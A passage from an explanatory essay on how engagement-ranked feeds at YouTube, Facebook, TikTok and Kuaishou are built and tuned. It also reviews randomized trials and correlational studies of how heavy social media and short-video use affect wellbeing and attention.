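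Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said YouTube's emphasis on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work. It also asked some viewers what they thought of particular videos and trained a model to predict how other viewers would have answered.

### Facebook's formula for meaningful interaction

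In late 2017, Facebook decided that it had focused too much on how long people spent on the platform. People were watching more professionally made video and commenting less, and its staff never fully worked out why. On 11 January 2018, the company announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that, according to internal documents, the company also made the change because it feared that people who had stopped commenting and posting would eventually stop using Facebook.

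Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the result:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an event reply, but otherwise the two accounts largely agree. A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The formula didn't consider whether a comment was friendly, so if interactions between friends counted in full, a five-word insult from a stranger was worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends.

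Facebook based these numbers partly on surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries. Respondents said that who interacted with them mattered more than the kind of interaction. In the published numbers, however, the kind of interaction can change the score by a factor of 30, while whether it comes from a friend or a stranger changes the score by a factor of about three. One reason may be that Facebook also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. Staff used the results to predict how much more people would post, so the weights partly reflected what would keep people posting.

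The change helped the business. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites an internal note that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. These could both be true, because the News Feed is only one part of Facebook.

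### What the formula rewarded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen after the change. But Facebook's researchers found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

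This is a correlation, and a dramatic story could attract both clicks and angry comments. Facebook's researchers also heard from political parties that had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they may have found it convenient to blame Facebook. A Facebook spokesman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some had been growing for decades.

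Staff were especially worried about reshares, which they found contained far more misinformation and violent content than other posts. One part of the ranking raised a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Facebook removed this part for posts about politics and health in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not want to launch the change if it materially reduced "meaningful" interaction. Later that year the company cut the value of the angry emoji to zero.

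By April 2018 the formula was also reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that maximising these interactions was no longer an effective way to get people to open the app more often.

### Why the next metric also failed

At Facebook and YouTube, each new ranking metric fixed an obvious failure and then produced another. In the early 2010s Facebook favoured posts that got likes and clicks, and clickbait filled the feed. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that the company then promoted professional news media to counteract the clickbait. In 2018 it began to favour interaction instead. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, then looked for a better kind of watch time.

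Part of the explanation is that publishers respond to the metric. Before 2018, a long comment thread under a post may well have meant that friends were talking. Once comments earned 30 points, publishers had a reason to start arguments, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to do so. Facebook had tested three versions of the formula on some of its users before launch, but small tests don't show how publishers will respond.

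Ranking would cause problems even if nobody changed their behaviour in response to it, because it picks the highest-scoring posts from a very large number, and those are likely to include the posts whose scores are most misleading. Facebook once asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. According to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the posts that reached the most people, especially the top one or two percent, received a larger share of "bad" answers and a smaller share of "good" answers than average.

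The new metrics still brought some improvements. Ranking by watch time penalised videos that people abandoned after ten seconds. Facebook's users found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, as the company had hoped.

### Why companies keep ranking by engagement

Companies have kept revising engagement ranking, but few have given it up, because it brings people back. Cunningham reports that experiments consistently find substantially higher long-run retention and more time spent with engagement-ranked feeds than with unranked ones. In 2016 Twitter began keeping one group of users on a date-ordered feed, and a 2022 paper found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with ranked feeds. Such experiments can't show what would happen if a whole platform switched.

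Companies that want higher retention have a reason to consider more than engagement when ranking posts. Cunningham says that the most engaging posts are often clickbait, scams or misinformation, and that platforms can raise retention further by also predicting quality. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users got a feed with fewer of these quality measures. Dropping the measures against clickbait and pages made mainly to show ads had the largest effect. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years.

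So a company that plans for the long term has a commercial reason to remove clickbait. It has less reason to remove hate speech, nudity or partisan attacks, which Cunningham finds tend to raise both engagement and retention. Many users have been fairly positive about such material when platforms have asked them, which makes it harder to argue that the ranking simply overrides what people want.

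## 2016 to 2026: the short-video feed

YouTube's 2016 ranker learned from lists of thumbnails, most of which nobody clicked. A short-video feed instead automatically plays one full-screen video at a time, and the user either keeps watching or swipes to the next. *On the Psychology of TikTok Use* (Montag, Yang and Elhai, 2021) dates TikTok, the best-known app of this kind, to September 2016. In China it is called Douyin and competes with Kuaishou. Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts later adopted the same format.

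### A reaction to every video

Users have to compare videos and choose one on a page of thumbnails, but on a full-screen feed they only decide whether to leave the current video, and they stay if they do nothing. On the Chinese platform where Luo and colleagues studied the bedtime campaign, a video repeats until the user swipes.

Filling the screen with one video also gives the company better data. A user who doesn't click a thumbnail may have rejected it or never noticed it, but nobody can overlook a full-screen video, so each one draws some reaction. Kuaishou's app has both layouts. *KuaiRand* (2022), which describes a public dataset from the app, treats clicks as a critical signal where users pick from thumbnails, and viewing time as an important one where videos play one at a time.

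These reactions accumulate quickly. On the platform that Luo and his co-authors studied, the average user gets about 400 videos a day in 1.8 hours, or one every 16 seconds, and watches only 120 of them for five seconds or more. *SILC* (2026) reports a similar number, 332 videos a day, for 100 TikTok users who donated their viewing histories. Someone watching ten-minute YouTube videos would finish about eleven in the same 1.8 hours.

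Engineers often look at the share of a video that a person watched rather than the viewing time alone, because fifteen seconds is all of a 15-second video but an eighth of a two-minute one. In the viewing records that *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses, these shares cluster near zero and near 100%, and 21% of videos got no viewing time at all. The share is therefore close to a yes-or-no signal of interest, although a video can also keep playing after the person has put the phone down.

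### From billions of videos to the next ten

Luo and his co-authors describe a system much like X's, but larger. When a user opens the app or nears the end of the videos already on the phone, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It scores each one using facts about the video, the time of day, the season and the user's embedding. The embedding is a long list of numbers that summarises what the user has responded to in the past. The system then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone.

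At 16 seconds per video, such a batch lasts about three to five minutes. Kuaishou sends six videos at a time, which would last about a minute and a half at the same pace. The next batch can then reflect how the user reacted to the last one.

### Trying things out on a new user

A new user has no history, so the system has to find out what they like by showing them videos. Showing someone more of what they seem to like is called exploitation, and showing them something else to see how they react is called exploration.

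A short-video feed can explore a user's tastes extensively because it can quickly make up for lost viewing time. Suppose a user watches cooking videos for 20 seconds on average. There is a 10% chance that they love chess and would watch a chess video for 60 seconds, and a 90% chance that they would swipe after two. A chess video then brings 7.8 expected seconds of viewing, 12.2 fewer than a cooking video. But if the user loves chess, each later chess video brings 40 seconds more than a cooking video would. Multiplied by the 10% chance, that is an expected gain of 4 seconds per later video, so four more videos make up for the expected loss. One video is rarely enough to tell what a person likes, so real systems need several tries. Still, a feed that serves 400 videos a day makes up the loss within minutes, while a service that recommends one film a week would need a month.

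Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, estimated how TikTok mixes exploitation of a user's known interests with exploration of new ones. They used 9.2 million video views from the histories of 347 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. They counted a video as exploitation if it had a visible link to something the user had done before, such as a hashtag shared with a recently liked video, and counted everything else as exploration. By this measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos users saw were exploitation.

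The estimate is rough because hashtags are a crude guide to content. Two videos can share a popular hashtag by chance. TikTok may also have picked an apparently unrelated video because similar users enjoyed it, which an outsider can't see. The researchers compared the results with those for automated accounts and for a randomised baseline, which helps account for chance matches but not for hidden personalisation.

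Tests with automated accounts give a rough idea of how quickly TikTok's feed adapts to a user. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), accounts that watched videos on chosen topics got steadily more of them. Accounts that liked such videos got a broad mix at first, then a strong concentration on those topics after about 1,000 videos, or roughly three days of ordinary use. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) found that watching 25 videos on a topic in one day was enough to build a profile. Its accounts searched for the topic first, which probably gives TikTok a clearer signal than watching whatever the feed offers. The 2025 audit also found that many earlier results about TikTok no longer held, so these figures may go out of date quickly too.

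### Updating the model within minutes

A feed can respond to a user without changing its model, because the model's inputs include the user's latest reactions. Updating the model lets it learn about new videos and changing tastes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built to update its recommendation model continuously.

Many recommenders train in batches, periodically updating on stored user behaviour. Monolith starts this way but keeps training while in use. When a user watches or skips something, the system pairs that action with the data the model used to make the recommendation, creating a new training example. The model then adjusts its parameters to reduce its prediction error. This update is much like the prediction-error rule for animal learning.

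Monolith trains the model on separate machines from those that serve users. Copying the whole model across would be slow because it takes up several terabytes, but most of that space holds the embeddings of individual users and videos, and only a small fraction of these change in any minute. Monolith therefore copies only the changed embeddings, about once a minute. If 100,000 embeddings have changed and each contains 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes. The rest of the network changes slowly, so Monolith copies it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

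Liu and colleagues tested the value of speed on a public dataset covering seven days of advertising. They measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time.

| Time between updates | With continuous training | With batch training only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
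| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Continuous training helped, but shortening the interval between updates from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each day. That gain depends partly on how out of date the comparison model was.

The Monolith paper says that ByteDance deployed the system in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses, although people often describe Monolith as TikTok's algorithm. The paper mentions short videos as a use for it, but both speed tests used ads. Fast updates plausibly help more with short videos, which go out of fashion quickly, but these results don't show how much more. Not all large feeds work this way, and the platform in the bedtime experiment updates its models in batches.

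### Training a ranker to bring users back

On X, people set the weights that turn predictions into a score. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou instead used reinforcement learning to choose weights that bring users back sooner.

Kuaishou already had eight models, which predicted reactions such as a long view, a like, a comment or a visit to the author's page. At each request, the new program looks at the user's profile, their reactions to the previous three batches and the available videos. It then picks eight weights between 0 and 4. The app scores the videos with these weights and shows the top six. When the user eventually leaves and comes back, the program learns how long they were away. It aims to minimise:

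first gap + 0.95 × second gap + 0.95² × third gap + …

A user who always returned after ten hours would have a total of 200, compared with 180 for one who always returned after nine. The total includes later gaps, so discouraging someone from returning next week counts against a batch even if it brings them back tonight.

Return times are hard to learn from because they arrive hours after the user has seen dozens of videos, and because people also come back late when they have been at work or asleep. Cai and colleagues therefore divided each return time by its predicted value, and trained separate programs for frequent and occasional users. They also rewarded the program immediately for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, since these tend to go with a quicker return. So the program still optimises engagement along with retention.

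The reward also includes a novelty bonus, which the program earns in situations it has rarely encountered, so that it keeps learning about them. To measure unfamiliarity, the engineers set up one network with fixed random numbers and trained a second to imitate its output. The second network does badly on user histories unlike those it was trained on, and its error becomes the bonus. The bonus therefore rewards reaching user histories that are unfamiliar to the program, and doesn't directly reward showing the user anything new.

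Kuaishou compared the program with an older automatic method for finding good weights, using random groups of users. After about 100 days, the program's group opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of people using it each day was 0.2% higher, and the share returning the next day was 0.053% higher. These gains are small but valuable at this scale, since 0.2% of 400 million daily users would be 800,000 people. The results had been more impressive in a simulator built from Kuaishou's records, where the program shortened the average gap by 7% compared with the older method.

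Cai and colleagues say retention reflects satisfaction. Retention is probably a better sign of satisfaction than a single click, because people tend to abandon an app that bores them. But someone who has tried and failed to give up the app also comes back quickly, and the program gets the same reward for that.

### How one promoted video changed the feed

The bedtime campaign shows how a feed can change after a small intervention. The platform raised the score of a reminder only until one had appeared in a user's feed, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a day. In the treated group, 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Overall use was still 0.8% to 1% higher in the treated group during the next six weeks, and late-night use was 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

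The mix of videos also changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games videos made up about 4.1% of the treated group's feeds, compared with about 3.9% of the other group's, a relative difference of 3.9%. Anime and sport also gained share, while books and cars lost it. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing more of. This supports the view that the system had learned something about people's tastes and adjusted their feeds.

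Other details fit that explanation less well. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games. The theory also predicts the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. Luo and his co-authors think the system got better at choosing videos within each category, though they can't rule out that the reminders made people like the platform more. Live-stream viewing didn't rise, which counts against that alternative.

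The effect is surprisingly large in any case. Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, a clip that generally lasted less than 30 seconds raised late-night use that week by an estimated 93%.

### Does novelty keep people watching?

The claim that novelty keeps people scrolling could refer to new videos, new topics or pleasant surprises. The supply of new videos varies little between apps and users, so it is hard to tell how much it affects scrolling. Topics and surprises vary more, and researchers have studied both.

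Roberts and David (2025), in *Technology Affordances, Social Media Engagement, and Social Media Addiction*, asked 555 college students to rate TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. The 18 questions covered how effortless each app felt, how accurate its recommendations were, and how often it surprised them with something they enjoyed. TikTok scored highest on all three. According to Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* (2025), the researchers concluded that these qualities increase engagement, which increases addictive use. David said effortlessness was the prerequisite and the other two wouldn't matter as much without it.

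The students answered only once, so the study can't establish this order of events. People who use TikTok heavily may rate everything about it more highly. TikTok also has the most data on its heavy users and may recommend better videos to them. The ratings do suggest that people find the feed surprising, but an unexpected joke on a familiar topic can also be a surprise.

In contrast, *Can't Stop Scrolling* (Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues) used the viewing records of 10,111 users of a large Chinese short-video platform and found that those with problematic use watched a narrower range of topics. The platform sorts its videos into 43 broad categories, 123 narrower ones and 796 very specific ones, such as a particular football team. Problematic users watched videos from fewer of the broad and middle categories but about as many of the specific ones, even though they watched many more videos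 overall.

The finding depends heavily on how the researchers identified problematic users. Only 239 people answered a questionnaire, which classed 137 of them as addicted. A model trained on their behaviour then labelled nearly everyone else, and put 61% of all users in the addicted group. In tests on surveyed users it had not trained on, the model was right 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for simply labelling everyone addicted. The model also used the number of categories a person watched as an input, so the labelling itself may partly explain the difference in range.

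A second measure gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues counted the users whose range was below the median. They found more of them among non-problematic users for the broad categories, but more among problematic users for the other two levels. If problematic users do watch a narrower range, this could be because long use gives the ranker more data to specialise with, or because people with one strong interest watch more. One heavy user told the researchers that short videos "offer more variety" than long ones. That is compatible with a narrow range, because a person can see hundreds of new videos a day about the same few topics.

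### Economic theory and a simulated remedy

Economists have a theory of addiction in which past consumption of something makes more of it worth more now. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, applied it to two sets of viewing records, one from 10,000 volunteers and the other from 1,411 Kuaishou users. Their equation is:

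value of a video = a × C − ½ × b × C² + w × C × T

C increases with the time spent on the current video, and T with the time spent on other videos earlier in the session. The first term makes watching worthwhile, and the second makes it less worthwhile as time passes. Xu and colleagues found that w was positive in both datasets, which means that having already watched makes further watching more valuable. On average, the value of watching rose for 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in the other, then fell as people tired.

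These are weak grounds for calling the behaviour addiction. The "value" is the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched, so it measures engagement, not enjoyment or harm. Because that share depends on viewing time, the equation partly explains viewing time with viewing time. The researchers also chose a setting that makes each earlier video count a tenth as much as the one after it, so T reflects only one or two of them. And people with a free evening will watch both earlier and later videos for longer, whether or not the earlier ones affect the later ones.

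Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate viewers and rearranged the videos so that popular categories took up less of the top of the feed. In the simulation, the peak came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and w became negative. They conclude that variety reduces addictive behaviour. But they used the same equation to train the simulated viewers and to judge the outcome, and no real person saw the rearranged feed. Kuaishou's experience with its own simulator suggests the effect would be smaller in a live test.

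### Same topic or a different one?

Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, tested how the variety of suggested videos affects viewers. They built a video site with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories, and 30 university students used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home page always showed an even mix of the categories. When a student opened a video, the suggestions next to it came either from the same category or from all five. Each student used each version for two days, and half started with the same-category version.

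| Median across students | Mixed suggestions | Same-category suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each video | 34.0 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Total watching time per session | 11.7 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |

Single-topic suggestions lengthened sessions by about half, mostly because students spent longer on each video. With mixed suggestions, students returned to the home page more often, after 31% of videos instead of 25%. They left the site at about the same rate, after 3.0% of videos with mixed suggestions and 2.5% with single-topic ones.

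All the students had plenty of new videos, so the experiment tested variety of topic, not novelty in general. It also replaced swiping with clicking. Someone who has just chosen a football video probably wants football, but someone on TikTok hasn't chosen anything, so the result may be weaker on a real feed. It is still the most direct evidence here, because the same people used both versions, and it goes against the idea that constantly changing the subject keeps people watching.

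New topics can still increase use if they suit the user. If Luo and his co-authors are right about the bedtime campaign, users watched more because the system detected an interest it had not been serving. Once exploration finds such an interest, exploitation can supply new videos about it. The best mix may also depend on the period a company cares about. Similar videos might prolong a single session but make the app dull within a month. Xu and colleagues suggest that similarity tires users, although their simulation links it to longer watching. Kim and Lee's four-day study was too short to show whether people given the narrower range of videos would eventually have come back less often.

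## 2017 to 2026: measuring harm to users

People may enjoy a long session on a feed, so the time they spend isn't in itself a harm. To find out whether heavy use hurts people, researchers need to know how the same people would have fared with less of it. Comparing heavy users with light ones can't show this, because unhappy people may scroll more. The most informative studies are therefore trials that get a randomly chosen group to cut down.

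### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2025) describes an early trial, published in 2020, that the pair ran with two other economists. They recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who left knew less about the news and were less politically polarised, and they said they were happier, less anxious and less depressed. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that their overall wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

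A standard deviation measures how much people differ. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of about 54%. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so the equivalent gain in height would be about 6 millimetres.

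Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered a random 27% of these people $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week only. The trial therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because the comparison group also took a short break, everyone knew the study was about quitting, which made it less likely that one group would give more hopeful answers than the other.

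Before and after the study, people reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. Averaged over both apps and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain. The researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance alone, and after they adjusted for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the threshold they had set in advance. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

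The trial also tracked phone use for about a quarter of the participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes less on it each day, but only 9 minutes less on their phones overall. People who left Instagram spent 20 minutes less on it each day, and all of that time went to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. So the trial mainly compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, and leaving all of these apps might have had a larger effect.

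Women aged 18 to 24 benefited most from leaving Instagram, with their score improving by 0.111. The estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large, and the true effects could be zero. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger people. The researchers hadn't planned either comparison in advance, and the differences between the four Instagram groups could be due to chance. The result for young women still deserves attention because critics had raised concerns about Instagram's effect on them before anyone saw these data.

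Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part in the trial. It excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the apps, which probably ruled out many of the people most attached to them.

### How much use do people regret?

In the deactivation trials, people left an app completely. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked how much of people's ordinary use exceeds what they would choose in advance. In early 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

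The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. That group used the apps for 56 minutes less a day, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, they still used them for 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, in which using something now increases the desire to use it later.

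A second randomisation gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits. When someone reached their limit, the app closed, and most people could not immediately override this. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% of those with the tool set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 for another three weeks of access, which suggests that they didn't fully trust themselves to stop on time without it.

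Allcott and his co-authors combined the two results to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems. They assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which makes the estimate cautious because people may still have overused the apps within their limits. On that assumption, temptation directly adds 22 minutes of use a day. But use also builds habit, so overusing an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow.

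The payment trial gives a rough idea of how much this adds. A reduction of 56 minutes in one three-week period led to reductions of 19 and 12 minutes in the next two. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, to about 8 minutes, then 5, and so on, the reductions would total about 108 minutes, or 1.9 times the original 56. For someone who resisted temptation in every period, the effects would accumulate in the same way, so the 22 minutes would eventually become about 42. The study's full model, which fits more of the data, gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use.

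People vary widely around this average. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% is less certain than the 22 minutes, which the researchers measured directly, because it depends on the model's assumptions about the form of demand and how habits fade. It also covers an unusual mix of products, including web browsers but not TikTok, and short videos have become much more common since 2020. The participants were not typical of American adults, although adjusting for demographic differences raised the estimate. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, so the same tool would probably have had less effect if it had been hidden in a settings menu.

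The payments improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations and the limits by 0.04, though the smaller effect could be chance. People reported better concentration and less distraction, but changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero. Self-control problems can therefore account for a lot of someone's screen time without making them noticeably unhappy.

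### Two weeks without mobile internet

If other apps absorb the time people save, a trial that blocks them all should have a larger effect. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. A random half blocked it first while the others waited, and then the groups swapped.

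Daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 in the group that blocked the internet first, and hardly changed in the group waiting its turn. In text messages sent four times a week, people rated how they felt at that moment from 1 to 10. The first group averaged 6.62 during the block, compared with 6.02 for the waiting group. The first group also did better on a test of sustained attention, and its mental health scores improved. The waiting group didn't improve in these ways until it blocked the internet too. People said that during the block they spent more time seeing others in person, exercising and being in nature, and slept slightly longer.

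The reported gains are 0.45 for wellbeing, 0.56 for mental health and 0.23 for attention. These figures are several times the Facebook effect, but they are on a different scale. The election trial divided the change by how much people differ from one another, while Castelo and colleagues divided it by how much individual changes differ. The second divisor is often smaller, because a person's scores two weeks apart tend to be similar, and this makes the effect look larger. The mood ratings allow a fairer comparison. On those, the groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations, which is still much more than the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram.

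The change was also difficult to make, as only 266 people set up the block and only 119 kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main results include everyone who answered all the surveys, whether or not they complied. Compliers did only a little better than the whole group, with a mental health gain of 0.68 compared with 0.56, perhaps because some of the others benefited from a few days of blocking. But people knew which condition they were in, so satisfaction at trying to cut down or an expectation of feeling better may explain part of the gain.

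Castelo and his colleagues also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three main outcomes, but 87.5% would do so by chance if each score were as likely to rise as to fall and the three moved independently. The differences between the groups are better evidence.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding feeds, because the block also removed email, news, shopping and games. A complete block also may not work best. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their phones for a week, while others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups were better off than people who changed nothing, but four months later the effects were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. The German trial relied on people's own estimates of their phone use, which are often inaccurate.

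### Using an app and wishing it didn't exist

Someone with perfect self-control might still use an app they dislike because everyone else is on it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap and reports an experiment that tested for it among more than 1,000 American college students.

Each student said how much money they would need to turn off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later pick an offer at random, and a student would get it only if it was at least the amount they had named. Exaggerating couldn't raise the offer, but it could make a student miss one they would have accepted. The researchers then asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to leave together.

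| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want to leave when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

On average, TikTok users value staying on the app at $55 if everyone else stays, but would pay $24 for nobody to have it. These averages imply that being without TikTok is $79 worse when others still have it than when nobody does. So people can sensibly keep using an app that makes them worse off overall. Among users who would rather be rid of the app, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

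This problem for revealed preference differs from the one self-control creates. The students' choices do show what they want given that everyone else is on the app, but not whether the app's existence is good for them. Economists often value a free service by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. By this method, a single platform may be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to Americans. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that such figures don't measure people's welfare properly because they take everyone else's use as given.

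The students' answers were not entirely consistent. About 60% of TikTok users attached a negative value to having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. Some students may also have liked the idea of everyone taking a month's break together without wanting to lose the app for good, and some may have been thinking of what was best for their friends. A general dislike of technology would still not easily explain the pattern, because only 5% would prefer a world without the Maps app, which the researchers included for comparison.

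If much of an app's harm comes from other people using it, trials that remove one person at a time will understate the benefit of everyone leaving. Someone who quits Facebook for a month, for example, may still miss parties that their friends arrange there.

Facebook opened at some American colleges before others in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. As Allcott and Gentzkow describe, mental health got worse where Facebook had arrived. Since whole colleges joined at once, the comparison includes the effects students had on one another. It is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, as long as students at the colleges that got Facebook early weren't becoming unhappier for other reasons. Facebook had no News Feed until 2006, so the result isn't evidence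 about ranking or endless scrolling, but if it is right, a social network can harm people without either.

### Short videos, mood and attention

None of these trials isolated short-video feeds, and the evidence on those feeds is mainly correlational. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) combined 58 studies with 96,676 participants. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of variation in one measure that the other can account for statistically.

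| Outcome | Correlation with short-video use | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.42 | 18% |
| Stress | 0.41 | 17% |
| Loneliness | 0.33 | 11% |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 7% |
| Depression | 0.24 | 6% |

In some of the studies behind these figures, people reported how long or how often they watched. In others, they answered questionnaires about problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that disrupts their life. Problematic use was associated with lower wellbeing and more distress. Routine use had a weaker and less consistent relationship with mental health, and its correlation with anxiety was practically zero (−0.02).

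Tang and colleagues conclude that how people use short videos may matter more than how much they watch. That may be right, but the questionnaires could account for part of the stronger correlation for problematic use. If a person counts as a problematic user partly because they report that watching distresses them or harms their daily life, problematic users will report more distress on average even if the videos didn't cause it.

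*The Dangers of Short-Form Videos* (2026) summarises another large review, by Nguyen and colleagues, which covered 71 studies and more than 98,000 people. Heavier or more problematic use was associated with worse performance on mental tests, most strongly for attention and impulse control. It was also associated with more anxiety, stress and depression. Marlene Ebster's review of 42 studies covered nearly 30,000 people, most of them teenagers and young adults. DW reports that its recurring findings were attention difficulties, weaker working memory and poorer self-regulation.

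The three reviews agree, but they probably include many of the same studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. Combining correlations also can't show which factor came first. Tang and colleagues used only the initial correlations from studies that followed people over time, and they excluded experiments that required people to watch particular videos.

Distress could lead to heavy use in several ways. An anxious person who can't sleep may pick up their phone, and a lonely person may watch videos because they have nobody to talk to. Nguyen and colleagues consider it highly plausible that people with anxiety or depression turn to short videos to cope. Tam and Inzlicht's experiments suggest that boredom could also contribute, since dull videos made people skip ahead more. Someone who already finds it hard to concentrate may also prefer videos that require only 20 seconds of attention.

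The influence could also run both ways, as when a tired person watches late into the night and is more tired the next day. Or a third factor, such as losing a job, could cause both low mood and long hours online. Researchers try to adjust for such factors. Allcott and colleagues tested how well this works by applying standard correlational methods to their own election data, and the results differed from those of the randomised trial in unpredictable directions. So the true effect of short videos might be smaller or larger than the correlations suggest.

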